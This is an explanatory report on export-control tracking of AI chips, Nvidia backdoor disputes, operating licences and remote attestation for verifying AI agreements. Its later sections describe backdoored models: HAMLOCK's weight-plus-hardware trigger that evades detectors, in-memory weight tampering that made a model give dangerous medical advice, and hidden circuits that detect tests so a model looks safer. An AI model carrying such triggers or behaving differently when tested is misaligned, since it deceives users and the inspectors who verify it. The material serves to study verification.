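The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025. In its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator justified the summons by saying that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems, that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to include tracking features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and told Nvidia to submit documents. A summons is not a penalty under those laws, and the regulator did not open a formal security review of Nvidia, although it had opened one of Micron.

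The regulator gave no details of the alleged security problems, and it produced no test result, technical description or altered chip. The tracking features were in a bill that Congress had not passed, and the claim about mature technology concerned what Nvidia could build. The regulator did not name its experts, but it may have been referring to an interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who used to design chips. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. He also proposed rules that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but he was not describing an existing switch.

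The timing suggests that American policy prompted the summons. A week earlier, the White House had published an AI plan that recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips. China's Ministry of State Security had warned on 21 July that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors. There was also a commercial dispute over the H20. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese doubts about the chip grew after American officials called it outdated and said selling it could slow Huawei's growth.

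Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. The regulator appears never to have published a finding on whether this was true. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. The reported instruction to state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips followed in November.

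Chinese companies had bought the H20 in large numbers since 2024, so the regulator had plenty of chips to examine. Its silence is only mild evidence that it found nothing it could show, because such chips are hard to inspect.

### What Nvidia rejected

Nvidia answered at greater length the following week in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor and that Nvidia's chips neither have nor should have kill switches. Location checks were still only proposals at the time, with no technical requirements (Taipei Times, 2025).

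Nvidia's statement makes two arguments. The first is that a secret backdoor is a vulnerability, and responsible companies remove vulnerabilities. The second is that a kill switch is a single point of failure, because one mistake or theft could disable many machines. That argument also applies to a documented kill switch. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

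The company accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone, and contrasts it with controls wired permanently into a chip. That contrast leaves out the important case of location software that a government could require owners to run, which would be neither optional nor wired into the chip.

### How a timed signal limits a chip's distance

In the method the bill's supporters favour, a server called a landmark, whose location is known, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signature identifies the chip. Because the number is random, the chip could not have prepared its reply in advance.

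No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Here t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. If the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,500 km of the server. Light in glass fibre travels at roughly two-thirds of c, so the limit falls to about 1,000 km if the whole route is fibre. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, because a smuggler could speed up the signal with a radio link.

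An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the reply arrive early. Forwarding the random number from a machine in Malaysia to a chip in China doesn't hide the chip's distance, because the extra journey delays the reply. Scher and Thiergart warn that a stolen signing key can defeat the test. The test locates the device that holds the key, which is sure to be the chip only if the key cannot be extracted.

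Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy uses Malaysia as an example in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A chip that replies quickly to a server in Malaysia must be fairly close to it. Shenzhen, where vendors have openly sold smuggled Nvidia chips, is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would rule out Shenzhen, but a reply after 20 would not. The reply has to be much faster near a border. A server in Hanoi, roughly 140 km from China, would need a reply in less than a millisecond to show that the chip was not in China.

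That millisecond has to include the time the chip takes to compute its signature. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page in favour of the bill, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 50 miles (80 km). Guaranteeing this over fibre would require the whole exchange to take no more than 0.8 milliseconds. The page mentions working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 but gives no measurements from them. Software can estimate a position more closely by comparing delays to several servers, but an owner can distort the estimate by adding a different delay to each.

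Satellite navigation would be a poor substitute for timed checks, because its signals don't get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Timed checks also look cheap. Transformer reports IAPS estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmark servers, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, concluded in September 2026 that signals of this kind were the cheapest of the options in the bill.

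The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposed the original bill, objects that timed checks are complex and often unreliable for finding a precise location. But export rules usually depend on which country a chip is in, so a rough location is often enough. The Center's stronger objection is that a chip in Singapore could belong to Google's cloud or to a shell company training a model for a Chinese customer, and its location would be the same. Timed checks can catch smuggling, but they can't show who is using a chip over the internet.

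### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. On 15 May, eight members of the House of Representatives introduced their own version, which would have required companies to include location technology in AI chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Companies would have had 180 days to comply after the bill became law.

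The early Senate version of the bill also directed the Commerce Department to study further measures, including methods "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out. The Center concluded that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch. That goes too far, because the bill only called for a study of these methods. But the wording helps explain why Chinese officials connected location checks with remote shutdown in July 2025.

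The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised bill in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares it with the 2025 text and reports that the revision doubles the main deadline to one year, gives the department two years instead of one to assess stronger mechanisms, and changes "shall" to "may" in the clause about requiring them. Rehman, who has no legal training and wants faster action, calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the bill passes.

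In June 2026 Bill Huizenga, a Republican sponsor, proposed adding the Act to the House version of the annual defence bill. The text in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is slightly weaker again than the March text. It requires location checks to the extent consistent with the Commerce Department's recommendations, rather than "to the maximum extent practicable". It also allows the final rule to omit a duty, included in the March text, to report chips whose location could not be confirmed.

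Huizenga's text lets the department choose among several mechanisms, and the choice can vary by region and by company:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- timed location checks through a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
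- any other method that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

An audit adds nothing to the chip, so it cannot be a hardware backdoor. Audits also suit sites with no outside network connection, as the Center for AI Safety points out in reply to companies that say such sites could not comply. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, and a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can arrange the stock beforehand.

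The rules would cover data-centre AI chips exported to any foreign country. They would not cover chips in the United States, ordinary processors or network switches. The department could keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it, but would not have to. It could also waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if they hurt American competitiveness and certain other conditions held.

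The Act's wording on kill switches is narrower than supporters suggest. The Center for AI Safety writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs the Secretary of Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing here would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) Read literally, this provision does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring a kill switch, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. A court might read the provision as a ban, but a foreign buyer could reasonably want a clearer promise.

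The text also does not direct the Secretary to require location mechanisms that need physical changes to a chip, so the immediate proposal is for software or firmware.

The Act's prospects improved in November 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Act was already in the Senate version of the defence bill, alongside two other bills on chips. Eastland reported in early December that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the final package, and that the three bills had changed little. Her sources expected the text within days, but as of 4 December Congress had not published it or passed the bill.

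If the final version kept Huizenga's deadlines and became law at the end of December 2026, the department would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September, and finish them by the end of 2027.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia developed its own location software while Congress was still debating. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report in The Standard, describes the software as an optional update that customers can install. The software locates a chip using signal delays and the chip's confidential-computing functions, which protect data during processing and allow the chip's identity to be verified. Nvidia built it mainly so customers could track the performance of large groups of chips.

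Nvidia announced the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that it became generally available in May 2026 as a free service for monitoring the health and integrity of AI chips. The service relies on telemetry, which is the regular reporting of measurements from a machine. Power use and temperature can show that a chip is about to fail, but they can also reveal when a company is training a model. The Center for AI Safety therefore argues that ordinary telemetry is more intrusive than an approximate location.

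On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive was due to face questions in Congress, Nvidia made the software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records will feed audits by the Commerce Department. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that Nvidia will visit sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

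Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. For comparison, the Center for AI Safety cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024. The requirement applies to companies that Nvidia knows it is supplying. Grunewald describes a different route, in which a shell company imports chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Software could show that these chips had stopped reporting, but someone would still have to find them. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed penalties or an enforcement procedure.

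The new requirement makes it hard to maintain that location checks are infeasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview in which Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could "of course" do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia has since required customers to use such a tool, which is better evidence of feasibility than Foster's recollection but doesn't show that the tool can withstand an owner who is trying to cheat.

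### Licences to operate a chip

A location check can show that a chip is in the wrong country, but it leaves the chip running. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require operators of advanced AI chips to have licences, and a chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. He had similarly told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. Foster also argues in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* for licensing AI chips and for circuits that prove a chip's location.

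Foster has not yet introduced the new bill, so its technical details are unknown. A January 2024 RAND report, summarised by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, describes one existing design, in which a licence would let a chip do a limited amount of processing before the owner had to renew it. The report also proposed restricting which other chips a chip could communicate with, which would make it harder to assemble a large cluster.

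A chip with an expiring licence of this kind stops unless it receives a renewal, whereas a chip with a kill switch keeps running until someone sends it a command. An owner might block that command by disconnecting the machine, but disconnecting a licensed chip only prevents it from being renewed. A licence is therefore much better at stopping smuggled chips. However, a network failure, a mistake at the licensing office or a quarrel between governments could also stop chips whose owner has done nothing wrong.

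A Chinese data centre that bought licensed American chips would therefore have good reason to fear a remote shutdown, even if it didn't suspect a backdoor. The seller would have told it about the power to withhold renewals.

### Four tests

Location checks, telemetry, licences and kill switches differ in whether the seller discloses them, whether the owner consents, whether they can disable the chip, and whether other people could misuse them.

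| Function | Disclosed | Owner consents | Can disable the chip | Open to others' misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry as an optional service | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, because it can reveal patterns of work |
| Fleet Intelligence as a requirement | Yes | Only as a condition set by the seller | Not by design | Yes, as above, and it reveals location |
| Timed location check under the Act | Yes | Only as a condition of export | Not by design | Possibly, through a flaw in the software |
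| Operating licence | Yes | Only as a condition of use | Yes, if nobody renews it | Yes, by anyone who controls or steals the power to renew |
| Disclosed kill switch | Yes | Depends on the contract | Yes | Yes, by anyone who can forge the command |
| Hidden kill switch | No | No | Yes | Yes, and the owner cannot prepare for it |

Only the hidden kill switch is a backdoor in the strict sense, although owners have little choice about accepting some of the others.

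Whether a function counts as a backdoor depends on whether it was disclosed, but the danger often depends more on whether it can disable the chip. A disclosed licence that can stop an entire data centre is much more dangerous than undocumented debugging commands, like those in Espressif's wireless chip, that work only for someone who already controls the machine. A government can sensibly refuse to buy chips with a kill switch even if the seller fully disclosed it, but it would be wrong to say it had discovered a backdoor.

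Consent is the hardest of these to apply. In a 2025 statement, Nvidia approved of software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent. A neocloud that must now run Fleet Intelligence knows about it, but can refuse only by giving up the Nvidia chips it needs. Many commercial contracts work this way, and most people would still call them voluntary. The neocloud's customers don't own the chips, and they may never see the contract that allows Nvidia to collect the measurements.

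A product can also contain a backdoor when its maker discloses only some of its functions. Suppose a company announces that its software responds to location requests, but the software also accepts an unannounced command to halt the chip. The halt function is a backdoor because it is hidden, even though the location function is disclosed. To rule this out, the buyer would need evidence about every command the software accepts.

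### Misuse and the Clipper chip

Critics of the Act worry that any required mechanism would give attackers something new to exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that a flaw in the mechanism could expose the location of chips in government and military systems, or let attackers disable them. It adds that old chips would keep their flaws for years and that tracking might need extra components and power.

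Several of these concerns apply more to the 2025 bill than to Huizenga's current text, which does not direct the Secretary to require new hardware or to apply the rules to chips in the United States. A flaw could still spread if manufacturers used the same firmware for all their customers. It would be easier to contain if it were in a separate program that exporters installed only on chips going abroad.

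The Center for AI Safety replies that a timed check would use channels that already exist. Nvidia's chips can already sign reports about their own state, and location software would run separately from AI jobs, without seeing the data. This is a good answer to the claim that the check needs a new way into the chip, but the new code could still contain mistakes, as could any software that accepts messages from outside.

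The Center also says that the owner would control the software. This matters because Nvidia distinguishes features the user controls from backdoors. But any owner who fully controls the software can turn it off, including the smugglers the Act is aimed at. The check can therefore work under the owner's control only if someone investigates when a chip stops responding. If the manufacturer instead prevents the owner from turning it off, the check becomes more reliable but also more like the controls Nvidia rejected.

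Both Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy compare the proposals to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government announced in 1993. The NSA developed it to protect calls and data while leaving the authorities a way to listen. Each chip had its own key, and the government would hold copies in escrow until it had legal authority to use them. Every message carried a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which helped the authorities find and use the right key.

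In 1994, the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze showed that a design flaw let users defeat the government's access through the backdoor. The chip at the receiving end checked the access field with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random fields until one passed. The conversation stayed encrypted, and the authorities could not find the key. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor, but it did not let strangers listen.

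Blaze's result is therefore weak evidence that a location check would help outside attackers, and better evidence that determined owners would cheat it. The nearest equivalent of using a false access field would be for an owner to sign the check's reply with a stolen key.

The comparison is also doubtful because Clipper needed special hardware and gave the government access to private messages, whereas a timed check can run in software and requires only a signature. The Center for AI Safety relies on these differences. An operating licence is closer to Clipper, because a third party would have power over the owner's machine and would have to secure the means of using that power.

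The government announced that it would have access through Clipper, so Clipper was also not a backdoor in the strict sense, although almost everyone calls it one. It still failed, and only one commercial phone ever included it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The case is good evidence that disclosure does not make customers accept a function they dislike, which was the commercial risk behind Nvidia's objections.

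Supporters answer that going without tracking would hurt sales more. If the US government cannot tell where chips are, it may restrict exports to whole regions where smugglers operate, and honest buyers there would lose access. Tracking would help American companies if it put off fewer customers than those restrictions would cut off, but neither side offers a measurement of this.

### Whether an open check feeds fear of a hidden one

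The July 2025 summons is evidence that even a proposal can feed suspicion. Nvidia had not yet released any location software, but the regulator still cited the American plans as grounds for concern. After Nvidia's software became public, The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reported that the technology was raising suspicion in Beijing, though experts had told Reuters that location checks need not weaken a chip's security.

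This reaction is partly reasonable. A buyer can infer from an announced check that the chip has a key suited to such checks, that its software can report to outsiders, and that the US government is willing to use both. A company that will carry out a disclosed order from its government might also carry out a secret one. But none of this is evidence that the company has received a secret order, and the signing key has ordinary commercial uses.

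A disclosed location check can also make a hidden one less useful. A government that can openly learn which country a chip is in has less reason to risk a scandal by hiding a tracker. But if the law provides for location checks and not remote shutdown, a government that badly wants to stop chips from running still has a motive to look for a hidden way to do it.

It is unclear how much Chinese policy would change if American lawmakers dropped their tracking proposals. Beijing had restricted Micron and promoted domestic processors before the Chip Security Act existed, and it wants to depend less on foreign chips for reasons unrelated to backdoors. The proposals probably made the accusation against the H20 easier to make, but they were unlikely to be the only reason Beijing discouraged its use.

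The design of a check can limit how much the owner has to take on trust. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it planned to publish the code for the part of its monitoring software that customers install. Outside experts can search published code for hidden commands, but they can't use it to inspect the firmware and circuits beneath it. An owner could also pass every location request through a separate computer that lets only the random number in and only the signature out. This would block most commands and nearly all of the data a hidden function might send. A malicious chip could still leak a few bits at a time, because some common signature methods use a random value that the chip generates, and the owner can't easily tell whether that value is really random.

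## What a backdoor could do to claims about an AI system

A location check can show roughly where a chip is, but an agreement on AI would also have to cover what the chip does. A developer might claim that it is running a particular, unaltered model and that users receive that model's own answers. It might also claim that it uses its computers only for declared work and is not, for example, secretly training a larger model. A hidden function that changes answers would make the first claim false, and one that changes records could conceal undeclared work.

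### A nearly ordinary model on an altered chip

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, stored in a file. A verifier can compare the file with an approved copy or search it for signs of tampering, but neither check shows what a chip will do when it runs the model. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that splits a backdoor between an image-recognition model and the chip that runs it. The attacker slightly changes a few of the model's weights, but the model still classifies images correctly. When an image contains a particular mark, small circuits in the chip replace the model's answer with one the attacker chose.

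With the malicious circuits, the simplest version of the attack worked on every marked image in four standard image collections. A more elaborate version worked on 93 to 100 per cent of them. Without the circuits, the same models gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6 per cent of marked images. Their accuracy on ordinary images was less than three percentage points below that of clean models.

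Two programs that scan models for backdoors found nothing, but they also missed a conventional backdoor that the researchers planted for comparison, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. Tools that examine a model's internal activity as it processes each image gave more informative results. They caught the conventional backdoor almost every time but did no better than guessing against the split one. Two other tools, which use only a system's inputs and outputs, also failed when the researchers tested the model and the altered hardware together.

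The experiment does not closely resemble a large AI data centre. Amgain and colleagues studied custom chips for small devices and excluded graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. They produced the circuits in chip-design software and argued that hardware tests would miss such small additions, but they did not run any of these tests. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, co-author Swarup Bhunia expects the method to extend to language models on custom chips and is working on it. As defences, he suggests inspecting the finished silicon and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

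The attacker also had to control both the weights and the chip. That would be difficult for an outsider but easier for a state whose companies make both. If an inspector tested a copy of a model on trusted computers and found it safe, the developer could still run the same file on altered chips and get different behaviour. Testing on the developer's own machines would not fix this, because a hidden circuit could detect the test and make the model look safer than it is. The inspector's result therefore applies to other hardware only if that hardware has no backdoor.

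### Changing a model after it has loaded

An attacker can also change a model's answers without altering a chip. In October 2026 Eclypsium, an American company that sells security for data-centre hardware, demonstrated this on an Nvidia platform. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Eclypsium's researchers remotely changed a model's weights in the machine's memory. One altered model gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. Another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

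The attacker generally needed access to a network that reached either a data processing unit (a separate chip that helps run a data centre) or the server's remote-management controller. Certain security settings also had to be off. Nvidia replied that it had found nothing in the scenarios that was new to the industry, and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium said the effectiveness of such protections depends on how owners configure and use them.

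In its reply, Nvidia disputes that the attack is new, but not that it works. Two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN called them credible. One was Joe FitzPatrick, who had publicly doubted Bloomberg's story about Supermicro. But Eclypsium has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the danger. It also has ties to Nvidia, because it joined the company's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025).

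An intruder could plausibly meet the network condition. Cyber Security News reports that a flaw Eclypsium disclosed in March 2025 let attackers get past the login on one family of management controllers. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The condition about security settings is harder to judge, because nobody appears to have published a count of how many AI data centres leave those settings off.

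The demonstrated attack used documented components and poor settings, not a hardware backdoor. A hidden function in a management controller could give an intruder the same access even if the login had no flaw, although properly configured memory protections might still stop the attack.

Damage to a model in memory can be much cruder, ruining its answers rather than steering them. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes an attack on the memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000, in which changing a single bit could drastically reduce a model's accuracy. In both cases, a verifier who checked the model file before it loaded would have approved a different model from the one that answered users.

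A verifier can test for such changes by running the same inputs on other hardware and comparing the answers. This should expose a change that affects many answers, but it would probably miss a backdoor like HAMLOCK's unless one of the inputs happened to carry the attacker's mark.

### Secure hardware for AI chips since 2020

Checking how a developer uses its computers requires records, which a dishonest developer would want to falsify. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report on how AI developers could support their claims with evidence, proposed secure hardware as part of the solution. Some general-purpose processors already had secure enclaves, which are protected areas that isolate a program and its data from the rest of the machine, but specialised AI chips did not. The report therefore recommended that industry and academia develop security features for these chips, or at least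 agree on how to use existing secure hardware for AI.

In one experiment the report cited, using an enclave on a general-purpose processor increased the time for each round of training a small image model from 12.3 to 12.9 minutes. The bigger obstacles were that the largest models needed specialised chips and that a company might have to pay for new security features with every new chip design.

The industry has since built part of what the report asked for. Nvidia's confidential computing extends an enclave's protection from the general-purpose processor to the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes it as an early-access feature in April 2025. At that time it worked within a single server but not across the many servers developers use to train the largest models, and Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated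 physical tampering. The company has since added further security features, and in September 2026 it announced another platform to protect against hardware attacks, according to Scripps News.

These products mainly protect a customer's data from intruders and from the company that runs the data centre. Verification between rivals needs stronger protection, because the most likely attacker is the chip's owner, who controls the building where it is kept and can spend months on the attack.

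### Remote attestation, step by step

Confidential computing can also produce signed reports about what a chip has loaded. This remote attestation has four steps:

1. During manufacture, the maker installs a secret signing key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip measures its software by computing a hash of each layer before running it.
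3. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the hashes.
4. The verifier checks the signature using the certified public key, confirms that the random number is the right one, and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

As in a timed location check, the random number shows that the reply is fresh. If r is the random number, h the list of hashes and k the secret key, the chip sends the report R = (r, h) together with the signature:

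s = Sign(k, R)

A valid signature proves only that something holding k signed R.

AI training also depends on code and data loaded after start-up. Petrie and Aarne describe a method being developed by the company EQTY Lab, in which the keys in the general-purpose processor and the AI chip also sign a temporary session key. The machine then uses the session key to sign the code and data it loads for training. An auditor who receives all the code, data and signatures can check that they match. A developer that doesn't want to reveal so much could instead let approved software examine the job and sign a short certificate that the job complied with the rules.

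### How attestation can fail

If the maker keeps a copy of the signing key, the signature check in the last step cannot stop the maker from forging reports. Anyone with the copy can write a report listing approved software, add the verifier's random number and sign it. The verifier will accept the report even if the chip is doing something else or does not exist. A maker allied with the verifier could instead sign a report of a violation that never happened and show it to other governments.

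The chip could generate its own key so that the maker never handles it. Some devices derive a key from tiny physical differences between chips, which also makes the key harder to read with scanning equipment. But a buyer would still have to trust the circuit that produces the key. A maker that used the weakened random-number generator Becker and colleagues designed could work out the key by trying a few billion possibilities.

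Makers also have to protect the separate key they use to sign firmware, because anyone who stole it could write malicious firmware that the chips would accept as genuine. In December 2026 the criminal group Inc Ransom claimed to have stolen 650 gigabytes of Nvidia files, including firmware materials, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026). Nobody has verified the claim, and the group did not list signing keys among the files. After a similar claim in November, Nvidia said it had found no indication of a breach.

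A false measurement corrupts the second step. The code that computes the hashes could run forbidden software but report the hash of the approved version. The chip would then sign this false report with its genuine key, and the report would pass the verifier's check. The maker could plant such code before delivery. The owner might also be able to install it later. Petrie and Aarne warn that someone with physical access can sometimes make a chip accept unauthorised firmware by disturbing its power supply at the right instant.

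A measurement can also be out of date. If an intruder changes the weights after the chip has measured them, as Eclypsium did with a model in memory, the report correctly describes a model that is no longer running. Nvidia's confidential computing blocks other companies' devices from reading the AI chip's memory directly, which may make this attack harder. Measuring more often would give an intruder less time between measurements, but repeatedly hashing a large model would slow the machine.

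If the hardware leaks data, all four steps can still work and give the verifier a true report, but whoever controls the leak may obtain the developer's model or training data. A developer that fears this will not agree to use the hardware, so the risk of a leak hinders verification indirectly. If the chip leaks its signing key, whoever receives the key can forge reports, which undermines verification directly.

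Researchers have also defeated current secure enclaves by physical attack.

Even perfect attestation can't prove that a developer uses its computers only as declared. A signed report can show that a chip ran a particular job, but it can't rule out that another chip ran a different one. The owner can also run unapproved software and not send a report. To rule out undeclared work, the verifier needs an account of how each relevant chip's time was used and a full list of those chips, which no chip can provide even if it has no backdoor.

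### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose trusting a much simpler device beside the AI chip, called a guarantee processor, instead of the chip itself. Both would sit inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, and all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor could then sign a statement that, for example, a developer used less than an agreed amount of computation to train a model, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model.

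If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including the signing key. Governments could also choose a version that permanently disables the AI chip. The guarantee processor could enforce rules as well as report on them, and changes to the rules would require the approval of several states.

Petrie and Aarne argue that this design reduces the need to trust the AI chip, because the guarantee processor can repeat some of the chip's calculations. An Nvidia Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so a guarantee processor with 1/192 of the chip's power could recheck the work of one unit. If it chose which work to recheck at random, it would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of catching a single false calculation. If the chip falsified 1,000 separate calculations, the chance of catching at least one would be more than 99 per cent. Rechecking is therefore much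 better at exposing large-scale cheating, such as a concealed training run, than a backdoor that changes one important answer.

The proposal depends on rivals trusting the guarantee processor and its enclosure. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives several reasons why they might. The device would be simple and contain none of the trade secrets in an AI chip, so its full design could be published. Experts from both sides could then study the design and compare random samples with it under a microscope. This is an advantage over asking Nvidia to publish the design of a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

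Publishing the design might not expose a subtle weakness, and Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the NSA put weaknesses into two American encryption standards. They propose that rivals design the device together and justify every choice to each other. An engineer who wanted to include a disguised flaw would then have to explain it to people looking for one. They think joint design is especially important for the enclosure, because physical defences are harder to prove sound than circuits or software.

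If rivals couldn't work together, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and every device would contain both. The device would send a message only if the two processors produced the same output, so neither side could falsify a report alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the cost of the security equipment from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost.

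Duplication protects against false reports better than it protects against shutdown. In one version of the design, the device would lock if the two processors' outputs did not match. Either government could then stop the other's chips by making its own processor produce a different output. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a single compromised processor might sabotage the chip, and suggest using three processors with majority voting. But that requires a third maker that each rival trusts not to side with the other.

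Representatives of both sides could also watch the factory, and inspectors could test perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be less than 10 per cent. Sampling would be little use against an attacker who needs only one altered device, and Aarne and Petrie say one might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

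These are proposals, although there is an early prototype that monitors a chip's power use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers, lists physical tampering and privacy among the unsolved problems. According to Petrie and Aarne, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under the American standard for tamper-resistant security modules, and it is unclear whether even those could withstand an attack by a state. Those devices are also small and specialised, whereas an enclosure for AI chips would have to let out a great deal of heat.

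Time is another difficulty. Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology ready by 2027, but estimated that new AI chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older hardware in advanced AI development, counting from when a chipmaker begins serious work. Modifying the network card in existing servers would be quicker, but an attacker could more easily separate the card from the chip it monitors. Petrie and colleagues accept that the first versions would not be entirely trustworthy, partly because no international body would have watched their production, and suggest using them as a temporary measure.

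### Who fears what depends on who made the chips

The party with most reason to worry changes with the origin of the AI chips.

| Maker of the AI chips | Who fears spying | Who fears shutdown | Who fears false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier's side | The prover | The prover | The prover, if the maker could forge evidence; the verifier, if the prover tampers with the chips |
| The prover's side | The verifier, if it runs secret tests on the chips | Neither side | The verifier |
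| A third country | The prover, and the verifier if it runs secret tests | The prover | Either side, if the maker might help the other |

When an American verifier checks a Chinese data centre that uses American chips, the chips come from the verifier's side. Besides spying and shutdown, the Chinese operator has to consider that Washington could use a backdoor to produce a signed report of a violation that did not happen. A denial from the chipmaker, like the one NVIDIA issued over the H20, would do little to reassure an operator that thinks the US government could order the company to lie.

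The American verifier can ask the chips' maker for technical help. Its main worry is that Chinese engineers could extract a key from chips in their possession or change the firmware. A hidden function known only to the American side might help detect such tampering, so the American government has a motive to include one. This makes the Chinese operator's suspicion reasonable even if no such function exists.

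If the same data centre used Chinese chips, the main danger would be that they sign whatever the Chinese government wants. The American verifier might also hesitate to run a secret safety test on them, because the developer could learn the questions and train its model to pass. If the verifier insisted on attaching its own monitoring equipment, the operator would again have reason to fear spying or shutdown, though it could limit what the equipment can send or control.

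In an agreement between China and the United States, both countries would be provers. If both used American chips, China would face nearly all the risks. Its data centres could be spied on or shut down, and it would have to rely on American chips for reports about American data centres. The United States would mainly worry about physical tampering in China. If each country used its own chips, neither would have to fear a hidden kill switch in them, but each would doubt the other's reports.

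Chinese authorities have reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, so the two sides are moving towards separate suppliers. Separate suppliers may make an agreement politically easier, because the risks would be more equal. They would also make attestation less useful, because each side's verifier would rely on reports from chips that the other side had designed.

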